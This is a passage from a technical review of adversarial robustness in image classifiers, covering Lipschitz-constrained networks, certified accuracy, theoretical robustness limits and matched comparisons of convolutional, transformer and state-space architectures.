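Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives an image a score of 1.9 for "cat", 1.2 for "dog" and less for everything else. The margin is 0.7 and the guaranteed radius is 0.7/1.414, or about 0.495. A change of length 0.4 can cut the lead of "cat" by at most 0.57, which leaves 0.13. If L were 10, the same scores would guarantee a radius of only 0.0495.

A large margin is little evidence of robustness if L is unknown. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary convolutional network had a margin of 10.2, but that margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so L must be at least 100. A 1-Lipschitz network had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST* that multiplying all the scores by a constant scales M and L equally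 and leaves the radius unchanged. The same rescaling can make a PGD attack fail, even though the network is no more robust.

### Building layers that do not stretch

Ordinary convolutional networks also have a finite L, but the product of the layer constants usually overestimates it badly. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, the two together leave the input unchanged. Their true constant is 1, but the product is 4. For twenty layers with a constant of 2 each, the product gives a bound of about a million.

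The product is exact for linear layers that preserve every length, which means that their matrices are orthogonal (WᵀW = I). Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, obtain such a matrix from a smaller, unconstrained matrix V:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

Multiplying by W reverses the part of the input that lies in the span of V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged. W is orthogonal for any V with linearly independent columns, so ordinary gradient descent can train V.

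Convolutions need an extra step, because making each small filter orthogonal does not make the whole convolution orthogonal. A Fourier transform turns a circular convolution into a separate matrix multiplication across the channels at each spatial frequency. Lai and colleagues apply their formula to each of these matrices and then transform the result back.

An alternative is to rescale each layer's weights, either by dividing them by an estimate of their largest singular value or by shrinking each column enough to guarantee that the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The standard estimation method approaches the singular value from below, so stopping it early makes the estimate of L too small and the claimed radius too large. Programming errors can also invalidate a certificate. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which flawed software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images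 at ε = 1.58, although attacks found more adversarial examples than that figure permits.

The strongest recent design has no learned spatial filters. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) prove that a convolution on a single channel, with wrap-around edges, preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. It also adds a learned position vector, which breaks the shift equivariance of these blocks. On CIFAR-10, the position vector raised certified accuracy from 72.1% to 73.2%, so exact shift symmetry does not explain the network's robustness.

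In a standard transformer, the sensitivity of an attention layer has no upper limit over all possible inputs, because attention scores are products of patch vectors. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified as robust at radii comparable to those for convolutional models.

A 1-Lipschitz network may still have tiny margins, so limiting L is not enough by itself. Training usually subtracts an offset from the correct class's score before computing the loss, so the loss stays high unless that score is well above the others.

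### Certified accuracy and what it costs

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least ε. The usual choice is ε = 36/255 (about 0.14) in the ℓ2 norm, which requires a margin of 0.2. A perturbation of this size is small. If it is spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, each number changes by about two thirds of a step on the 255-step brightness scale. An ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 can produce a change 12 times as large in the ℓ2 norm.

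The table gives the best results of Lai and colleagues (BRONet, 2025) and Hu and colleagues (LipNeXt, 2026) at these radii.

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | ε (ℓ2) | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 87.2% | 36/255 | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 36/255 | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 52.3% | 36/255 | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 36/255 | 41.2% |
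| ImageNet | LipNeXt, trained for a larger ε | 41.0% | 1 | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the loss of clean accuracy has become small. LipNeXt scores 2.5 percentage points below the normally trained network of Mądry and colleagues, although it needed 512 million parameters and extra computer-generated training images. On ImageNet, it scores about 31 points below the large transformer of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, which had far more training data. The last two rows of the table give a fairer comparison, since both networks have the same design and about two billion parameters. Training for the larger radius lowered clean accuracy by 16 points.

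Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and accuracy under an attack is an upper bound. Lai and colleagues measured both for a smaller BRONet with 81.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack as the attack and the same norm and ε.

| ε (ℓ2) | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% |

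The gap grows from 6 to 22 points. The certificate assumes that the margin shrinks at the maximum possible rate throughout the change, which may be far too pessimistic for larger changes. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the two figures at 36/255 were 29.2% and 36.3%, and clean accuracy was 41.0%.

The protection is also much weaker in another norm. A larger BRONet kept 68.8% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack at 2/255 but only 21.0% at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 45.8% at 8/255, though under a weaker attack. Networks trained specifically for ℓ∞ certificates reach about 35% certified accuracy at 8/255, with clean accuracy near 50%.

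### Why more data helps more than a better layer

Lai and colleagues put seven kinds of constrained layer into similar networks, with the same loss and training data. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. Adding generated images had a larger effect, raising certified accuracy from 73.2% to 79.2% in a LipNeXt network of fixed size.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, conclude that the amount of training data is the main factor in robustness. They found that 1-Lipschitz networks are flexible enough to fit their training images robustly but fail to generalise to new ones. Brau and colleagues reported that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

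Prach and Lampert also prove that a robust classifier can exist and still be impossible to learn from the available data. In their construction, an input has d − 1 large coordinates, each +1 or −1, and an arbitrary lookup table assigns a label to every combination. The last coordinate is tiny, and its sign always equals the label. A classifier that uses only this coordinate is 100% accurate, but an attacker can erase it. Using the lookup table instead is both 100% accurate and robust, but the table has to be learned from examples. With n training examples and d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7, the table has at least 64n entries, so the training data contain at most one entry in 64. Averaged over all possible tables, any learning method has a robust accuracy below 51%. The theorem shows that such a data shortage is possible, but not how severe it is for real images, which are far more regular than a random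 table.

### Guarantees for tasks with a symmetry

All these certificates measure a change by its length, which can be misleading when the task has a symmetry. Take a graph of four nodes with a single edge, between nodes 1 and 2. Renumbering the nodes can put that edge between nodes 3 and 4. A comparison of the two edge lists finds one deletion and one insertion, although the graph is the same. The symmetry-aware distance in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* is the one that remains after the best alignment:

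d̂(x, x′) = min_g d(x, gx′).

For graphs, this is the number of edges that someone would have to add or remove to make the two graphs identical apart from how their nodes are numbered. For point clouds, it is the distance left after the best reordering, rotation and shift.

With the matching correction to the output, a prediction f(x) counts as robust if

d_out( f(x), g⁻¹f(gx′) ) ≤ τ

for every transformation g and every x′ within ε of x. Here g⁻¹ undoes the transformation before the comparison, and τ is the largest acceptable change in the output.

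If f is equivariant, then f(gx′) = g f(x′), so g⁻¹f(gx′) = f(x′) and the condition becomes ordinary robustness. For example, if an existing proof shows that changing up to three edges cannot alter the output of an equivariant graph network, the same proof covers every renumbered version of those graphs, including ones whose edge lists differ in hundreds of places. This does not require computing the aligned distance, which is NP-hard for graphs. With an ordinary network, g remains in the condition, and the proof must cover every transformation.

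Many equivariant architectures have no built-in robustness certificate, but randomized smoothing can provide one. If p is the smoothed probability of a class under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, then Φ⁻¹(p) is a 1/σ-Lipschitz function of the input, whatever the underlying network. To preserve equivariance, the noise and the voting rule must respect the symmetry. Gaussian noise does so for rotations because it has the same distribution in every direction.

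In one experiment, two smoothed classifiers of point clouds, PointNet and DGCNN, exceeded 80% accuracy. They share a symmetry, since both ignore the order of the points, but DGCNN had significantly higher provable robustness. In another experiment, the bounds on the change in predicted molecular forces were 2 to 13 times smaller than the model's average test error, but they applied only to displacements of at most 2 femtometres, roughly 1/50,000 of the length of a chemical bond.

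The definition is appropriate only if the task has the symmetry. For example, a network that ignored all rotations could not tell a handwritten 6 from a 9.

### Limits set by overlapping classes

No architecture can correctly classify two inputs from different classes if the attacker can make them identical. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, derive a minimum error rate from this fact. If two such inputs are within 2ε of each other, the attacker can move both to the midpoint, where any classifier will be wrong about at least one. If the two classes are equally common and a share m of each can be paired this way, robust accuracy cannot exceed 1 − m/2. Optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the best matching between two distributions, gives the largest possible m and therefore the strictest limit. Some classifier attains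 that limit if the choice of classifier is unrestricted.

For example, suppose the inputs are single numbers, normally distributed with standard deviation 0.5 around 1 for one class and around −1 for the other. A threshold at zero is 97.7% accurate. An attacker with ε = 0.5 can shift every input towards the other class, which moves the means to 0.5 and −0.5, and no classifier can then exceed 84.1% accuracy. With ε = 1, the attacker can make the two classes identical, which limits accuracy to 50%.

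The argument assumes nothing about the classifier, but it requires knowledge of the data distribution and the attacker's budget. If no two inputs from different classes are within 2ε of each other, it allows 100% robust accuracy. Standard image datasets appear to meet this condition at the usual budgets, judging by the class separation that *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* relies on. Overlap between classes therefore probably does not explain a certified accuracy of 81.7% on CIFAR-10 at such a small radius.

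### The law of robustness

A different limit comes from the size of the network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider models with p parameters that fit n noisy training labels more closely than the noise level. If the inputs have d dimensions, then, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

L ≥ √(nd/p).

If inputs are scaled so that a typical one has length about 1, a model with L near 1 therefore needs about nd parameters, whereas about n are enough just to fit the labels.

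The proof relies on isoperimetry, the assumption that a function with a small L is almost constant over the data. Precisely, an L-Lipschitz function differs from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant of the distribution. With d = 3,072, c = 1 and L = 10, a difference of 1 or more has a probability below one in a million. Such a function can hardly fit labels that switch at random between two values. The chance that one fixed function fits all n labels is roughly exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly eᵖ noticeably different functions, so one is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

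*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) lists the three assumptions. The labels must contain noise, the output must depend smoothly on parameters of limited size, and the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry or come from a mixture of distributions that do. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) adds that isoperimetry improves on a standard probability bound only when L is below √(d/c), which is about 55 in the example above.

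CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so nd is about 154 million. The LipNeXt network that reached 73.2% certified accuracy without generated images has 256 million parameters, so by this rough count it meets the law's size requirement. That size is necessary but not sufficient, and the law does not apply to a network that does not fit the label noise. The bound depends on architecture only through the parameter count p, so it is the same for a convolutional network and a transformer with equal p.

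## Convolutional and transformer image classifiers trained alike

Most image classifiers have no robustness certificate, so researchers compare the worst-case robustness of their architectures by attacking them. In the first comparisons, vision transformers appeared more robust than convolutional networks. Later studies matched the networks more closely, and most of the transformers' advantage under attack disappeared.

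### The claims of 2021

In March 2021, two groups reported that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) found that convolutional layers could make a network easier to attack, and that transformer blocks, alone or mixed with convolution, made it harder to attack. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) tested shifted data. Transformers pre-trained on enough images handled corrupted photographs, and images whose texture conflicts with their shape, considerably better than convolutional networks did.

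Bai and colleagues objected that these comparisons did not isolate the effect of architecture. The default comparison was between ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 25 million parameters, and ViT-B, a transformer with about 86 million. The networks could also differ in training data, the number of passes over it (epochs), and data augmentation (random edits to the training images). Any of these differences might have produced the gap.

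### One pair of networks, matched in size

For their own comparison, Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters, on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs. ResNet-50 reached a clean accuracy of 76.9% and DeiT-S reached 76.8%. They used the usual training recipe for each type of model. ResNet-50 used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and no strong augmentation. DeiT-S used AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, and three kinds of augmentation. RandAug applies random edits such as rotations and colour changes, MixUp blends two images, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another.

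After this normal training, the transformer was about four points more accurate than the convolutional network under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.001, but both fell to zero at 4/255. The smaller radius is about a quarter of one brightness step, finer than an ordinary image file can record, so the lead has little practical value.

The more informative test came after adversarial training, which used one PGD step per image at a radius of 4/255. The table gives the results at the same radius.

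| Network | Activation function | Clean accuracy | 100 steps of PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

When each network uses its usual components, the transformer is 9.1 percentage points more accurate than the convolutional network under AutoAttack. Replacing the convolutional network's activation function eliminates this difference.

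The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. GELU, the usual choice in transformers, multiplies x by Φ(x), which gives a similar curve without the corner. Its slope rises only from 0.42 to 0.58 between x = −0.1 and x = 0.1. Adversarial training uses gradients twice, first to find the altered image and then to update the weights. Bai and colleagues attribute ReLU's poor result to its lack of smoothness.

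The remaining difference of 0.01 points is five images out of 50,000. Unlike in the tie at zero, a difference could have appeared at this level. The comparison covers only one pair of networks, one norm and one radius, with a single figure for each network. It rules out a large advantage for either architecture in this setting, but not an advantage of about a point.

"Trained alike" also needs a qualification, because no single recipe suited both networks, and the tie is between networks trained with different recipes. Adversarial training of DeiT-S at first failed, with about 4% accuracy under five steps of PGD, because strong augmentation and attacks together made the training images too hard. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised accuracy to about 44%. When DeiT-S used the convolutional network's recipe instead, its accuracy under 100 steps of PGD fell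 from 40.3% to 31.9%. Conversely, adversarial training of ResNet-50 collapsed with AdamW. If both networks had used the convolutional recipe, the GELU version of ResNet-50 would have been about eight points more robust than the transformer.

### Whether an activation function counts as architecture

Bai and colleagues describe GELU as part of the transformer's training recipe. This is debatable, since designers choose the activation function before training and it remains in the finished network. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) treats the number and position of activation layers as architecture. If the activation function also counts as architecture, the experiment shows a large architectural effect, because changing that one component changed robust accuracy by nine points.

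But GELU acts on each number separately, so it makes no assumption about neighbouring pixels, positions or symmetries, and either type of network can use it. The narrower definition is therefore the useful one for asking whether built-in assumptions about images protect a network. Under that definition the result is a tie, since the inductive biases that distinguish convolution from attention made no measurable difference once both networks had the same activation function.

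### Patches of texture

Bai and colleagues also tried an attack that covers up to 10% of the image with four patches drawn from a dictionary of textures. Without adversarial training, ResNet-50 kept 19.7% accuracy and DeiT-S kept 47.7%, a much wider gap than under pixel attacks.

The training recipe was responsible here too. DeiT-S had trained with CutMix, which pastes rectangles into images much as the attack does, and ResNet-50 had not. With CutMix alone, ResNet-50 reached 49.1% accuracy under attack. With all three of DeiT-S's augmentations, the closest comparison, it reached 48.6%, and with CutMix and RandAug it reached its best result, 52.4%. When the attacker could place ten patches instead of four, ResNet-50's accuracy was 34.5%, still 5.6 points above the transformer's. The ranking may differ under attacks designed specifically for transformers.

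### Accuracy on shifted data

On average-case tests, however, DeiT-S did better than ResNet-50. It scored 12.2% against 3.2% on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, and 13.0% against 8.3% on Stylized-ImageNet. On ImageNet-C, where a lower score means less error, it scored 48.0 against 57.9. The best training recipe Bai and colleagues found for ResNet-50 closed between a third and just over half of the gap, depending on the test.

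They also tried distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. A ResNet-50 taught by DeiT-S scored 5.2% on ImageNet-A, while a DeiT-S taught by ResNet-50 scored 10.9%, more than twice its teacher's score. Since neither training recipes nor distillation transferred the advantage, they credited the transformer's "self-attention-like architectures". The results support an effect of architecture, but they are weaker evidence for an effect of attention in particular, because the two networks differ in many other parts.

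Two of the same researchers soon took the opposite side. Wang and colleagues trained every network with the same 300-epoch transformer recipe, kept the amount of computation close to that of DeiT-S, and moved individual features of transformers into convolutional networks. Three changes helped:

- The network begins by cutting the image into separate patches, where ResNet-50 begins with overlapping 7 × 7 filters. In one variant, patches of 16 × 16 pixels raised accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet from 10.6% to 17.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 79.7% to 78.5%.
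- Larger filters, up to 11 × 11 in place of 3 × 3, let each layer combine information from a wider area. The gains levelled off at the largest sizes.
- Each block has fewer activation and normalisation layers. Position matters a great deal here. In one variant, keeping only the first of three activation layers improved accuracy on every test, whereas keeping only the last lowered clean accuracy from 79.6% to 68.8%.

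The table compares the paper's final network, which has no attention, with the two standard networks. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of the ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of them.

| Network | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C (error) | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 9.9% | 51.2 | 39.2% | 27.7% |
| DeiT-S | 16.2% | 42.8 | 41.9% | 29.1% |
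| Robust-ResNet | 18.6% | 42.3 | 45.9% | 33.0% |

The lead on ImageNet-C is too small to mean much, but the other leads are between two and four points. A network can therefore have the advantage that Bai and colleagues found without using attention, and a good part of that advantage came from how the network divides up the image.

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They rejected equalising recipes, arguing that it handicaps one side, and criticised the 100-epoch schedule for making DeiT perform well below its best. They also doubted that parameter counts measure capacity. Two versions of the same large transformer have 307 and 305 million parameters, but the second needs about four times as much computation because it uses smaller patches. They found "no clear winner"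 when they compared each architecture at its best, mostly after pre-training on a larger version of ImageNet. The convolutional models included ConvNeXt, a modern design that borrows many features of transformers but not attention.

One of their experiments directly tests whether attention leads a network to use better evidence. They joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph so that either half was enough to predict the label, and fine-tuned each network on the pairs. When they then replaced the photograph with a random one, accuracy stayed above 95%. When they replaced the digit instead, accuracy fell to roughly 50%, no better than guessing. Convolutional networks and transformers both behaved this way, so attention did not stop a network from relying on the easier half and ignoring the other. ConvNeXt depended slightly less on image backgrounds than the transformers did.

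The criticism of the short schedule is partly justified. With 300 epochs, DeiT-S reached 79.9% clean accuracy and ResNet-50 only 78.1%, so the shorter schedule lowered the transformer's accuracy more. Bai and colleagues repeated the shifted-data tests with the longer schedule and found that the transformer still outperformed even a convolutional network twice its size with similar clean accuracy. However, the two architectures' tie under AutoAttack was measured with the 100-epoch schedule.

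By the end of 2022, experiments had shown that architecture clearly affected performance on shifted data when the training recipe was fixed, but the effect came from particular components that designers could use in either convolutional networks or transformers. The evidence that convolution or attention itself mattered was even weaker for pixel attacks than for shifted data.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

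Newer studies cover many more networks, but few match them as carefully. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) adversarially trained 40 pre-trained networks, with 5 to 90 million parameters, on six small datasets, tuning the settings for each one separately. It measured accuracy on clean images, on common corruptions, and under AutoAttack in three norms. A convolutional network did best on every dataset. A ConvNeXt ranked first overall, averaging 66% accuracy across all tests and datasets, and a hybrid of convolution and attention came second with 62%.

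These results contradict the 2021 claims, but they do not show that convolution is better, because the networks had different pre-training and the ranking mixes average-case and worst-case tests. The ranking also depends on the training objective. Convolutional and hybrid networks gained most from TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's predictions on the clean and altered image. Attention-based networks did about equally well with TRADES and ordinary adversarial training.

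Elsewhere the transformer is slightly ahead. *EasyRobust* (2025), a software toolkit with its own benchmark, reports that a small adversarially trained transformer beat a ResNet-50 of similar size by 4.3 points under AutoAttack. That gap is less than half of what ResNet-50 lost from ReLU alone in the earlier experiment, so a difference in activation function or augmentation could easily account for it. Training recipes still differ in recent work. Of the four adversarially trained networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a ResNet-101 was trained with SGD on a shorter schedule, while a ConvNeXt and two transformers were trained for 300 epochs with AdamW and stronger augmentation.

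Changing the training method can reverse which architecture is more robust. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compares networks that learned image features without labels. Under a weak PGD attack, a transformer trained with DINO kept 51.0% accuracy and a ResNet kept 25.7%. With MoCo v3, the ResNet kept 42.4% and the transformer 33.4%. A stronger PGD attack reduced all four networks to about 1% accuracy or less, as expected without adversarial training.

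The choice of optimiser also affects robustness. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), a transformer with 303 million parameters performed close to random guessing after adversarial training with AdamW, but kept considerable robustness when trained with Muon, a newer optimiser. A comparison that used only AdamW would have greatly understated how robust the transformer could be. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) still presents the matched experiment of 2021 as the correction to the early claims, and adds that transformers are more fragile during adversarial training.

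*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) instead concludes that vision transformers are generally more robust, though it grants that the best convolutional networks are comparable. It bases this conclusion on a score for how much a network relies on low image frequencies, not on accuracy under attack. For average-case robustness, *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) tested whether the background misled classifiers of bird photographs. Transformers did no better than convolutional networks once the comparison was fair, and the paper criticises an earlier study for pre-training the two unequally.

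Changing the architecture may help so little because different architectures share a weakness. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, and an attacker can exploit the resulting interference. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports this interference in a vision transformer, in ResNet-50 and in MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. If the interference is an important source of vulnerability in ordinary classifiers, replacing convolution with attention would not remove that source.

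### State-space models

State-space models are a newer alternative to both families. They process the patches of an image as a sequence and keep a running summary h, which each new patch x updates:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ,  yₜ = C hₜ.

If A, B and C are fixed, the outputs equal those of a convolution with one very long filter, whose weights are CB, CAB, CA²B and so on. Mamba, the best-known model of this type, computes B, C and the step size of the update from the input, so the effective filter changes with the image. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of patches, while attention's grows with the square of that number. VMamba, a version for images, scans the patches in four directions.

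Early tests of VMamba resembled those of transformers. In *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification*, Du, Li and Xu (2024) attacked normally trained networks with five steps of PGD at 1/255. The smallest VMamba kept 28.3% accuracy, compared with 7.3% for the smallest Swin, a transformer that computes attention within local windows. The gap narrowed to about 13 points for the largest versions. They also found that the gradient for one of VMamba's parameters was hard to estimate during the attack, so gradient masking may explain part of VMamba's lead.

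Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, included convolutional networks and larger radii. At 1/255, the smallest VMamba kept 24.0%, ConvNeXt 20.2% and Swin 12.6%. The larger "base" versions of all three kept between 30% and 33%. At 4/255, every network they tested was below 1%. As with DeiT-S and ResNet-50, the normally trained networks differed only under weak attacks. After adversarial fine-tuning, the order depended on the dataset. VMamba did best on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but an ordinary vision transformer beat it on the much smaller images of CIFAR-10.

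State-space models are competitive on shifted data but not clearly better. Malik and colleagues found that the smallest VMamba had a slightly lower error on corrupted images than ConvNeXt and a clearly lower one than Swin. *RNN as Linear Transformer* (2025) compared attention and Mamba networks that had the same kind of self-supervised pre-training. The attention networks generalised best to shifted versions of ImageNet, and the Mamba networks did nearly as well.

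Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) ran the most closely matched attacks, in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*. They trained several small state-space models from scratch on CIFAR-10, with the same depth, width and optimiser, and attacked them at a radius of 0.031, or about 8/255. Without adversarial training, all scored below 1% under AutoAttack. The table shows three of them after adversarial training: S4, which has fixed parameters; Mamba, whose parameters depend on the input; and Mega, which adds attention.

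| Model | Trained on PGD examples, tested with PGD | Trained on PGD examples, tested with AutoAttack | Trained with TRADES, tested with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 36.19% | 30.90% | 30.55% |
| Mamba | 35.98% | 33.07% | 29.87% |
| Mega | 40.53% | 25.79% | 37.50% |

When trained on PGD examples, the model with attention is the most robust of the three under PGD but the least robust under AutoAttack, so testing only with PGD would have ranked these models wrongly. When trained with TRADES, it is the most robust under AutoAttack by seven points. Whether attention helps or hurts robustness therefore depends on the training objective.

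On MNIST, S4 trained on PGD examples scored 99.92% under PGD, 53.26% on clean digits and 0.26% under AutoAttack. Accuracy under a worst-case attack cannot exceed clean accuracy, so the higher PGD score was itself a sign that the attack had failed. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models had overfitted to PGD.

All the networks in their experiment are state-space models or hybrids of them. Nothing in these results suggests that Mamba is an exception to the pattern found for convolution and attention. A firm answer would require adversarially training all three kinds of network from scratch at equal size, each with a recipe that works for it, and testing them with AutoAttack.

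## How much architecture adds when models are adversarially trained

In the matched comparisons, convolutional networks and transformers usually reached robust accuracies within a few percentage points of each other when both were adversarially trained with suitable recipes. Training data, network size and training procedure have changed robust accuracy by more. Architecture has a small effect on robustness to the kind of attack used in training and a larger effect on robustness to other kinds.

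### Replacing the first layer

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, adversarially trained three kinds of network with the same procedure. ConvNeXt is convolutional and lowers the resolution of its feature maps in stages. ViT uses attention and keeps one resolution throughout. Isotropic ConvNeXt has ViT's layout but replaces attention with convolution, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of attention.

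Singh and colleagues also varied the first layer. A standard ViT cuts the image into separate patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and a standard ConvNeXt cuts it into patches of 4 × 4. They replaced this step with a ConvStem, a short stack of convolutional layers whose small, overlapping filters move two pixels at a time. Each layer halves the resolution, so ConvNeXt uses two layers to match its original reduction by a factor of 4, and ViT uses four to match its factor of 16. The change adds few parameters, increasing the small ViT from 22.1 to 22.8 million.

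All the networks were trained against ℓ∞ attacks with a radius of 4/255. The table gives their accuracy under AutoAttack at that radius and for two norms they were not trained against, ℓ2 with a budget of 2 and ℓ1 with a budget of 75. The ℓ1 budget limits the total change over all pixel values, which run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Small network | First layer | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
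| ConvNeXt | Patches | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt | ConvStem | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt | Patches | 44.2% | 36.6% | 14.9% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt | ConvStem | 45.9% | 49.2% | 27.9% |
| ViT | Patches | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT | ConvStem | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |

Under the ℓ∞ attack, the ConvStem added 4.1 points for ViT and 0.9 for ConvNeXt. These figures may overstate its effect because all the networks were trained normally before adversarial training, and the ConvStem versions had 100 extra epochs of normal training because no ready-made ones existed. When adversarial training started from random weights, which removes this difference, the gain was 2.6 points for ViT and 0.5 for ConvNeXt.

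Replacing attention with convolution in the ViT layout changed ℓ∞ accuracy by only 0.2 points with patches, but attention was 2.2 points better with the ConvStem. Convolution alone therefore does not explain why the ordinary ConvNeXt beat its isotropic version by 4.4 points. A more likely reason is that the ordinary ConvNeXt reduces resolution in stages, although it also has 28% more parameters. Swin, a transformer that also reduces resolution in stages, fits this explanation. Singh and colleagues list ℓ∞ accuracies of 56.2% for a Swin and 55.8% for a ConvNeXt, both from another project and with about 88 million parameters.

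Comparing the ConvStem result with earlier work, average-case and worst-case robustness may respond differently to the same component. Wang, Bai and colleagues found that cutting the image into patches helped normally trained convolutional networks on shifted data, but Singh and colleagues' networks did better under attack without the patches. The two experiments used different networks and training, so the contrast is suggestive at most.

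### Attacks in other norms

Either of the other two budgets, if spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, would change each value by less than the ℓ∞ limit. The danger is that an attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels. An ℓ1 budget of 75 is enough to turn 25 pixels from black to white, which an ℓ∞ attack at 4/255 cannot do.

Here the choice between ConvNeXt and ViT matters more. The table compares the larger versions, which both have a ConvStem and about 88 million parameters and were adversarially trained for 250 epochs.

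| Network | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 75.9% | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| ViT-B | 76.3% | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |

ConvNeXt leads ViT by 1.5 points under the ℓ∞ attack used in training but trails it by 7.2 and 8.7 points under the other two attacks. The models are nearly equal in size, clean accuracy and training, so the choice of architecture probably changes which attacks a model resists better, rather than making it more robust to all of them. A leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks would rank ConvNeXt first, but a user who cannot predict the attacker's norm might prefer ViT.

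The ConvStem, by contrast, made the small networks more robust in all three norms. Its effect on larger networks was mixed. In ViT-B trained for 50 epochs, it raised ℓ∞ accuracy by 2.6 points and ℓ2 accuracy by 2.2 but lowered ℓ1 accuracy by 1.9. Singh and colleagues also replaced InternImage's usual convolutional stem with patches, which left ℓ∞ robustness intact but reduced ℓ2 and ℓ1 robustness. They leave open why the stem has this effect.

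Training can move vulnerability in the same way. Starting from a normally trained network raised the ℓ2 accuracy of the small ConvNeXt with patches from 28.9% to 42.4%, the same as the ConvStem version at that stage. Strong augmentation then raised the patch version's ℓ∞ accuracy by 4.9 points but lowered its ℓ2 accuracy by 4.3. In the ConvStem version, the same augmentation raised ℓ∞ accuracy by 5.3 points and ℓ2 accuracy by 5.4. The ten-point ℓ2 gap between the two ConvNeXts in the earlier table therefore comes from the stem and the augmentation together, not from the stem alone.

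### Scaling laws and a ceiling near 90%

To measure the effect of scale, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, kept to one family of architectures. They adversarially trained wide residual networks, a kind of convolutional network, with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million computer-generated images in the style of CIFAR-10. For generated images of a given quality, they modelled the loss under attack as

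L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, α, β and E are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. Better generated images reduce E as well as the second term, so low-quality images limit robustness however many of them there are.

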